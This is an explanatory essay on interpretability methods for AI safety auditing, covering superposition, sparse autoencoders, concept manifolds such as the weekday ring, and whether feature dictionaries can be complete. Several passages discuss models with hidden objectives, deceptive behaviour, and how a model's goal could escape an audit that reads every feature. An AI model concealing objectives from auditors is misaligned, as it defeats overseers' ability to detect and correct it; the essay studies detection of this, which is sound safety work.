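# Geometric descriptions of neural networks in safety auditing and intervention

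## Features, manifolds and what safety work needs from them

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms the numbers through a series of steps called layers, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the numbers each layer produces. Interpretability researchers use these numbers to try to explain what happens inside trained networks. They describe what a network represents in two main ways. Some compile a long list of separate concepts and give each one a direction in the space of the network's possible internal states. Others describe shapes in that space, including curves and surfaces on which related concepts lie and paths that the network's state follows from word to word.

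Safety researchers care how a model's internal state is described because they can learn less from its written output than they used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shifted over the past year from the long-term goal of decomposing networks completely to work with nearer-term safety uses. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no visible working. When reasoning isn't written out, investigators have to examine the model's internal state, and they need a way to describe what they find.

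### Activations, features and superposition

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector called an activation, which is an ordered list of often several thousand numbers. We can think of an activation as a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

A feature is a single direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the concept is present. The idea goes back to work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general form, in which a network represents several concepts at once by adding up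 their directions, each multiplied by its strength. Many practical tools assume that concepts are represented this way. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a known quantity from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Steering means changing activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, most simply by adding a multiple of one feature's direction.

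A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, but a model trained on a large part of the internet presumably has to distinguish far more than a few thousand concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal, of which a high-dimensional space has a great many. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

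Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. The network stored more features than it had dimensions only when it included a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes small amounts of interference.

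Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to real language models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) considers the general hypothesis that *d* neurons can store many more than *d* features (a neuron is a unit that contributes one number to a layer's vector). Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, thinks the field misread its founding examples, and estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle view, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the layers' neurons. If the sceptics are right, researchers could read many concepts directly from the neurons, though few do so now. Shone and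 Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most current tools work with learned features, with directions in the residual stream, or with separate models that put an activation into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool of the last kind and used it in auditing, so auditors have options other than features and shapes.

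### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds the direction for a concept that somebody has already thought of. To find directions without naming the concepts in advance, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction as a sum:

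x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the activation and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector b is a constant offset, the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a vector of length one, the direction of feature *i*, and the number fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in this particular activation. The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. The SAE computes each strength as

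fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a learned vector of weights and cᵢ a learned threshold. Because of the ReLU, a strength is either zero or positive. Training adjusts b and all the dᵢ, wᵢ and cᵢ to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of all features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. With λ at zero, the SAE could rebuild each activation from an arbitrary mixture of hundreds of directions. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero, so the SAE rebuilds each activation from only a few features. Sparsity also makes the problem solvable, because with more directions than dimensions, an activation can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways,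 and requiring few active features picks out a good one.

The features an SAE learns make up its feature dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A person or another language model labels each feature after looking at the passages on which it is active. The training objective does not depend on what the language model later does with the activation, so researchers can use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check on its label. But it also means that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while dividing them in a way that does not match the model's own computation. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

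### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for concepts that need more than one direction. They took feature dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped features with similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In one group, the activations for the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Months also formed a ring, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

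A manifold is a curved, low-dimensional structure in activation space on which the values of a concept lie, and the ring is the standard example. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely than mathematicians do. A few numbers, called intrinsic coordinates, specify a position on a manifold. Latitude and longitude are enough for the surface of a globe, although the globe sits in three-dimensional space, and a single angle is enough for the weekday ring, although the activation has thousands of entries. A point is off-manifold if it lies in a region that the model's activations do not reach on ordinary inputs, such as the empty middle of the ring.

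Engels and colleagues tested whether the weekday ring is just two ordinary features plotted against each other. They call a two-dimensional pattern irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes turns it into either two statistically independent quantities, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be, or a mixture of features that never occur together, as breeds of dog might be. The ring scored high on their measures of irreducibility. However, a ring in the activations does not prove that the model computes with it. GPT-2 has the ring but gets only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" right, against 31 for Mistral 7B. The evidence is better for Mistral 7B, because changing the position on the ring changed which day the model gave as its answer.

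The ring shows where an activation can be, but not how it moves from one place to another. A dynamics account describes how a model's internal state changes from token to token, or from turn to turn in a conversation. Each new token produces a new activation, and the series of activations traces a path. Suppose a chatbot starts a conversation by treating the user as a student and, over twenty messages, comes to treat the same user as an attacker. A feature list gives the strengths of "student" and "attacker" at each token. A dynamics account is meant to show whether the state drifted or jumped, what caused the change, and whether the state would have returned. This is useful for safety if it can be used to detect the change before it appears in the chatbot's behaviour.

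### Two meanings of "linear"

The slogan that features are linear causes a good deal of confusion, which the weekday ring helps clear up. The ring lies in a flat plane, which is a linear object, but no single direction in that plane gives the day. Suppose Monday is at angle zero, the other days follow at equal steps around the circle, and we measure how far each day extends in Monday's direction. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both −0.90. Tilting the direction a little separates the pairs, but the days then fall in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which is useless as a measure of time. A straight line has two ends, so it cannot represent the cycle of the week.

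A probe that uses a single direction can still detect one particular day. For example, any score above, say, 0.8 in Monday's direction means that the day is Monday. Seven such directions, one for each day, would identify every day but would not capture the order of the days.

Chris Olah of Anthropic took up the problem in a July 2024 note, "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?" (*Circuits Updates*, 2024), prompted by an early version of the weekday work. Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, which means that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors, and represents a stronger presence of a feature by multiplying its vector by a larger number.

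Olah thinks that the mathematical property of linearity matters far more than whether every feature is one-dimensional. If linearity failed, researchers would have to rethink how to read a network at all, whereas if some features had several dimensions, most existing work could adapt with little change. The weekday ring fits his definition. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, distance along the ray shows how strongly the day is present, and changing the day means turning to another ray. Engels and colleagues similarly found that the largest variation within their weekday group was in intensity, which appears as the radius of the ring, and they suggest thinking of the whole as a cone. They also accept the distinction between the two properties. The ring is linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.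 Olah's definition would exclude a curve that crossed one ray twice with two different meanings, because points on the same ray have to mean the same thing at different strengths.

On this view a manifold is something like an infinite, continuous family of one-dimensional features. Olah suggested continuity as a criterion for preferring the manifold to the family. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that counts in favour of a single continuous object. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The early phrases shifted toward the previous day and the late ones toward the next, so the model does represent times between the seven days, at least in that model and for that concept.

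### Four demands

An alignment audit investigates a model for undesired objectives or behaviours. An auditor who begins with no particular suspicion wants an inventory of the model's concepts to go through. The inventory must include everything relevant to the model's behaviour, and a person or automated agent must be able to review all of it.

Detection means finding a hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. A description helps if investigators who do not know the objective find it more often with the description than without it. Probes are of limited use for this because training one requires a guess at what to look for.

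Safety work also involves control. Developers who find an unwanted behaviour want to reduce it without retraining the model. A steering method meets this need if it changes the intended behaviour by the intended amount and leaves the rest of the output coherent and otherwise unchanged.

Safety work also needs claims that others can check. A claim about a model's internals is checkable if it predicts the result of an experiment that could have turned out otherwise and that outsiders with access to the model could run. A feature label such as "deception", or a drawing of a ring, may persuade people who want to believe it without giving others a way to test it.

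In practice, a description can meet one of these demands and not another. The weekday ring works well as a checkable claim but adds only one entry to an inventory. A dictionary of a hundred thousand labelled features already looks like an inventory, but someone would have to check each label separately.

### The case for geometry and the case for dictionaries

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, the post that opened the interpretability company Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* in May 2026, gives the fullest statement of the geometric programme. It compares neural networks with ordinary programs, which operate on data structures such as stacks and lookup tables. Nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. Goodfire argues that geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks, and that researchers who understood both the structures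 and the operations on them could know when models will fail and could "evaluate and audit them with confidence". On this account, trustworthy auditing requires understanding the geometry, and a list of directions leaves out part of what the network computes with.

Goodfire supports the argument with a small experiment. It trained a model to predict the next image of a car in a valley, given the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along that curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, either the activation left the manifold and the image became garbled, or the line crossed another part of the curve and the car jumped to that position. The result is clear, but it covers only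 the position of a toy car. Goodfire's wider list of known manifolds includes numbers, months, colours and the tree of life in a model of genomes, but not concepts such as deceit or loyalty to a hidden goal. On truthfulness, Goodfire claims only that ordinary steering will work robustly if the concept's geometry is a straight line and will fail if the geometry is more complex.

Defenders of feature dictionaries start with a practical argument. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or enumerate the space of a large model's internal states without first decomposing it into parts that a person can understand one at a time. SAEs and related methods supply such parts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) highlights algorithms that find feature vectors automatically and at scale as a recent advance. By contrast, researchers found most of the manifolds in the literature by looking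 for concepts they had already chosen, such as weekdays or numbers.

Anthropic's researchers also use dictionaries in their daily work. Their *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying, pick out the important active features, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts. This is laborious because even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern syntax or particular tokens and are irrelevant to safety.

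The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Goodfire credits SAEs with breaking a model down at scale and without supervision, and a later post in its series describes a pipeline that discovers manifolds from SAE features. Engels and colleagues also found the weekday ring that way. They object to stopping at the individual feature. Goodfire calls the problem shattering, meaning that one manifold is split among many features that each cover a small stretch of it. A defender of dictionaries can reply, with Olah, that the small stretches are legitimate features and can be put back together afterwards. That reply depends on the dictionary containing all the pieces and on someone being able to tell which ones belong together.

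## Whether a list of features can be complete

An auditor who wants a list of a model's concepts needs to know whether the list is complete. The idea that interpretability could one day supply a complete list is older than today's feature dictionaries, and it began as an argument about what safety would require.

### The argument for enumeration

Olah (2023) notes in *Interpretability Dreams* that people worried about safety would like to be able to say things like "a model will never lie" or "a model will never manipulate us". Testing can't establish such claims, because machine learning usually measures average performance on inputs from some distribution, but the worry is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any the testers tried. Olah thinks the problem may be slightly easier if only deliberate failures count, though he finds it very unclear how to define those.

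Nobody can check every possible input to a model, and nobody can check every possible activation, because the volume of activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A list of features is finite. If every activation is a sum of features from a known list, and the model computes everything from those features, then an investigator who has checked every feature and every connection between features has in some sense checked all of the model's behaviour. "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 paper that Olah co-wrote, describes this as having a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network, meaning that researchers could make statements that begin "for every feature". The paper also suggests that searching the whole list could catch problems nobody had thought to test for.

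The 2022 paper rejects the crudest version of the check, which passes a model if it has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, because a model that represents the world will also represent its unpleasant parts. A model needs some notion of deception just to follow the plot of a crime novel. The more promising claims are about circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. For example, an auditor might try to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its user.

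Olah names two obstacles, superposition and scale. Even if researchers could extract every feature, a large model might have far too many for anyone to read. He hopes features come in families, such as curve detectors in an image model that differ only in orientation, which would let people understand a whole family at once. Other AI systems could also read the features, but then the auditors would have to trust those systems. Olah calls the whole plan a "vague, highly speculative idea" and says it has a significant chance of not working.

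The plan requires a more complete list than most other uses do, because every claim that a model will "never" do something depends on certain features being absent. An auditor with a list of only half the model's features can show that a particular feature is present, but can't show that one is absent, because it might be in the missing half.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Enumeration also depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which is that models represent everything they compute with as directions, and that a person can understand each of these features on its own. If it is false, even a very large catalogue of features would not fully describe the model. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that language models represent many concepts as directions, and researchers on all sides of the debate accept it. But in 2024, a researcher working on SAEs at Google DeepMind argued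 that the strong hypothesis is probably false and that the enumeration plan would not work without it.

Part of the critique concerns intermediate quantities. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A language model may well keep similar quantities in its activations. An SAE could learn a feature for such a quantity, but people label features by reading passages of text, and they would learn very little about a counter that way.

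A deeper objection is that a system can act on something it doesn't represent anywhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because a search through many positions favoured it. The choice results from the search as a whole, and there may be no single variable that holds the reason. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as though it were trying to spread its genes, but has no internal representation of that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, even a perfect list of its features would have no entry for the goal, and an auditor who read every entry could still approve the model.

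The chess example doesn't carry over directly, because language models contain no explicit search procedure and the critic would be surprised to find one hidden in their weights. The argument therefore shows only that a model could have a goal with no corresponding feature. That possibility undermines a plan meant to give guarantees but, as the critic acknowledges, matters much less when dictionaries are used only to find examples of worrying behaviour.

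Researchers can measure how far existing dictionaries are from a complete list, whether or not the strong hypothesis is true. A dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained, and its contents depend on its size and the training run. Many of its features are also inactive on some cases that their labels seem to cover. Reducing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

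### Variance that a dictionary misses

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how much variance it explains. They divide the average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction by the average squared distance between each activation and the mean activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is zero if the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly.

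In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found evidence that making dictionaries larger would not bring this fraction to zero. They studied the error left by SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models and could predict about half of it with a linear function of the activation. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. They measured error by the overall fraction of variance, which later work has shown can be badly misleading.

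Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to massive activations, a handful of entries in an activation that are far larger than all the others. They occur at certain tokens, often the first in a text, and can be much the same whatever the text is about. They also attract the model's attention mechanism, through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. Because they are so large, most of the variance lies in a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

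An SAE can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing PC1 and doing a mediocre job on everything else. Take the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, and divide the total variance into 100,000 units. PC1 accounts for 99,888 of them, which leaves 112 for all the other directions combined. The SAEs leave 37 units unexplained, so they explain 99.96 per cent of the total. But they reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 37 missing units come out of the 112. In general,

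unexplained fraction outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained fraction / (1 − PC1's share)

and here that is 0.00037 / 0.00112, or about 0.33. Dictionaries that appear to miss almost nothing in fact miss a third of the variance in every direction but one.

The figures for four of the models show that the usual score provides little information. The last column gives the result of Delisle and Tan's proposed correction.

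| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Outside PC1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Qwen's dictionary has the best total score of the four but the worst score outside PC1. Ranking the dictionaries by total score, the usual measure, would put Gemma's last, although it captures more of the variance outside PC1 than Qwen's or Llama's.

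Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This helps Qwen a great deal. Its standard SAE can use 64 features per token, and on tokens with massive activations it used about 63 of them to help rebuild PC1. When Delisle and Tan ran models on the reconstructions in place of the real activations, the corrected SAEs did up to 44 per cent less damage to the models' predictions. Outside Qwen, however, the correction reduces the error by less than 5 per cent, and in nearly all of the models it leaves between a tenth and a quarter of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Enlarging the dictionary reduces the unexplained part only slowly. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, doubling the number of features cut it from 14.9 to 13.1 per cent.

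These dictionaries were fairly small, with four features for each dimension of the activation, and the problem is milder in many public ones. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the error outside PC1 is only 2 to 5 per cent larger than the reported error, in some cases because the developers rescaled the activations before training. In Gemma Scope 2, however, it is about twice the reported error.

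Unexplained variance also doesn't measure how many concepts a dictionary is missing. The unexplained fifth or quarter might be mostly noise, or it might contain thousands of concepts that each contribute very little. Adding a concept that matters for safety but appears once in a million tokens would hardly change the score. So even after the correction, a small unexplained fraction is poor evidence that a dictionary is complete, although a large one suggests that it is incomplete.

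### Features that change with the run or the size

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, then two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this, explicitly addressing the hope that SAEs can list all of a network's features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights.

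Paulo and Belrose matched each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other, choosing the pairs to maximise their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They did the matching twice, once with the weights that detect each feature and once with the direction that represents it. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

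Pooling the features from several dictionaries may still not give a complete list. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and on average about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. That proportion fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unshared features made sense. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted very well where the feature would be active. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. Features that recurred in many runs had better explanations on average, but a single run clearly misses some good concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space but shouldn't be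 treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

How much the runs disagree depends on how the SAEs are trained. Most of these SAEs used a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Runs agree more when the SAEs are trained with a penalty on total strength, like the one described in the previous section. In the eight models for which Delisle and Tan compared training rules, about 46 to 66 per cent of features recurred under TopK and about 69 to 85 per cent under the penalty. They also cite later work in which individual features differed between runs but the subspaces they spanned stayed largely the same. In that case, the runs may be dividing the same region in different ways. Paulo and Belrose mention a possible reason for this: each run might break up a curved representation differently. The next section discusses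 this shattering of manifolds.

Delisle and Tan found that in most models the important features were the least stable, which matters because an auditor might accept a changing list if the important features stayed on it. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. In five models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features.

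PC1 is again responsible. TopK limits how many features can be active but not how strong they are. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from one feature that points along it, or from several that point only partly along it, provided that their other parts cancel out. There are infinitely many such combinations, and each run produces a different one. If a researcher then switches off one of these features, the other parts no longer cancel out. This adds errors to the reconstruction in directions unrelated to PC1, which makes the feature look vital. To confirm this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1. In the four models they tested, this caused 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature.

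The features responsible make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary, and training without PC1 removes the effect. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurs rises from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. For an existing dictionary, leaving features that align with PC1 out of the ranking works about as well and requires no retraining. Either method helps anyone who uses importance to decide which features to study, but does little for an inventory, because the share that recurs across the whole dictionary stays between 44 and 68 per cent. A hidden objective that seldom affects ordinary text would probably not be among the 50 most important features anyway.

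Dictionaries also change with size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features don't break down into simpler ones. To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. A feature's similarity to those in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome well, so they used it to sort the features.

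They compared two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Of the features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse wherever that feature was active. The same thing happened at each further doubling they examined, up to 12,288 features, so each SAE was incomplete compared with the next larger one.

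Larger dictionaries also contain more compounds of simpler features, so the largest dictionary is not necessarily the best. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and it needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with only one. Because training rewards sparsity, it can push the larger SAE towards the nine features, even though they contain no information that wasn't in the six.

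Leask and colleagues looked for compound features by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones on average. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick the feature from five candidates, it chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the combinations accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the study covered only two models and none of the very largest SAEs. Still, the result makes it hard to say what a complete list would contain. "Einstein" might be one entry, several, or both, depending on the size of the SAE.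 An auditor looking for a compound idea such as "conceal this from the user" could face the same uncertainty.

### Features that cover part of their concept

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, the feature may not behave as its label suggests. Reading the passages on which a "harmful request" feature is active can show that it responds to harmful requests, but not how many it misses.

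In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a systematic reason for such misses, which arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents these as two perpendicular directions of length one, and adds them when it processes "short". An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty on total strength is 2λ. But the SAE could instead learn a "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature alone, at strength √2, reconstructs the activation exactly, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. To get this lower penalty, the SAE has to keep the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on some words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the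 specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

A small artificial example with four known features confirmed the mechanism. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features.

They then looked for absorption in real dictionaries, mostly for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. One dictionary has a feature that is active on most words that start with S but inactive on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a probe trained on the same activations identifies its first letter. A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as strongly active, so it supplies roughly the same amount. Switching this feature off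 made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had almost no effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction. So the dictionary did contain the information that "short" starts with S, but in a feature where people would not think to look for it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and it was more common in wider or sparser dictionaries. Their method probably understates the problem because it counts only clear cases, in which the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes its place. They warn that dictionaries may be unreliable for tracking bias or deceptive behaviour. The mechanism gives some reason for concern, since deception has many specific kinds and a dictionary could easily have separate features for some of them. But the experiments were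 on spelling, where the right answers are known, so they don't measure how often a deception feature misses cases.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a method that works for any concept. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it was active, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the proportion of new passages that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. The method doesn't require a label for the feature, so a bad label can't distort the result.

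Most features were active on more than half of the new passages. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, Tian and colleagues mixed passages that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples and asked people to rate them without knowing which were which. The raters called 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones.

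About 6 per cent of interpretable features with serious gaps may not sound like many. However, the method covers only features that are active fairly often and that still respond when the passages are cut short. In the million-feature dictionaries this excluded 79 per cent of features. The rare ones, which an auditor might care about most, were largely left out. (A later section covers statistical tests for whether a single feature does what its label claims.)

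Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including one built to cope with growth. A larger dictionary has entries for concepts that a smaller one lacks, but its entries detect their concepts less reliably on average, and fewer of them recur in another run. Larger dictionaries alone are therefore unlikely to produce a list that an auditor could treat as complete.

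### Discovery without completeness

Some researchers think completeness is the wrong goal. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) responds to a run of discouraging results, after which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs a lower priority. One large evaluation tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the activations. In another evaluation, simple prompting beat SAEs both at detecting concepts and at steering a model toward them.

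Peng and colleagues observe that in all of these tasks somebody had chosen the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For instance, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline cannot train a probe for the answer before knowing what it is. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can pick out those that best predict clicks. The best predictor may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher did not know mattered. Peng and colleagues suggest the same approach for auditing, where a dictionary could reveal unsuspected concepts that bias a model's output.

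This use remains viable despite most of the problems above. A dictionary that lacks half of a model's concepts can still contain the one that explains a strange behaviour, and an auditor who finds it can check it directly. If different runs find different features, a second run may find a concept that the first missed. If a feature misses some cases, the auditor still knows which concept to train a probe for, and the probe will usually detect it more reliably than the feature did. Peng and colleagues see no conflict between finding a concept with an SAE and acting on it with another method.

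Discovery can't provide the assurance that Olah wanted from enumeration. If an auditor searches a dictionary and finds a hidden objective, it doesn't matter what else the dictionary left out. But if the search finds nothing, a hidden objective could still be among the features the dictionary left out. For Llama 3 8B, another run on the same data would have reproduced less than a third of the features the auditor searched.

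## How a feature dictionary breaks up a curved concept

If a concept lies on a curve, the number of features that an SAE needs for it depends heavily on how many may be active at once. Take a circle of radius one, an idealised version of the weekday ring, and allow one active feature per point. For each point, the SAE does best to use the nearest of its directions at the right strength. A point at an angle θ from that direction then has a reconstruction error of sin θ. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the largest possible angle is π/n, so

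worst error = sin(π/n)

and keeping the error within 5 per cent takes 63 directions. Now allow two active features. Three directions, 120 degrees apart, are enough to rebuild the circle exactly, because every point lies between two of them and is the sum of some positive amount of each.

The dictionary has 63 entries for the same circle or three, depending on a sparsity setting that researchers choose before training. The gap is wider for surfaces. A sphere needs at least 1,600 directions at the same tolerance if only one feature may be active at a time, but only four if three may be. So an auditor can't infer from a large number of entries that the model has many concepts in that area.

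### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, studied what real SAEs do with curved concepts. They generalize the usual picture of an activation as a sum of features by treating it as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. Only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For a sentence about a freezing Monday, the sum might include a point on the weekday ring and a point near the cold end of a temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the result is the usual sum of features. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold description as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

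An SAE's features are straight, so how it represents a curved manifold depends on the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. For a circle, that space is a plane. An SAE can represent a manifold like this in three ways.

In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the flat space. The same features are active for every point, and their strengths change as the point moves, much as map coordinates do. In shattering, each feature is active only on its own stretch of the manifold, like the 63 directions around the circle. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the manifold, so neighbouring groups overlap. Dilution often uses about ten times as many features as capture would need. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the worst of the three for interpretation, because its features neither serve as coordinates for the whole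 manifold nor clearly mark one place on it. All three can reconstruct the activations well, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one a dictionary is using.

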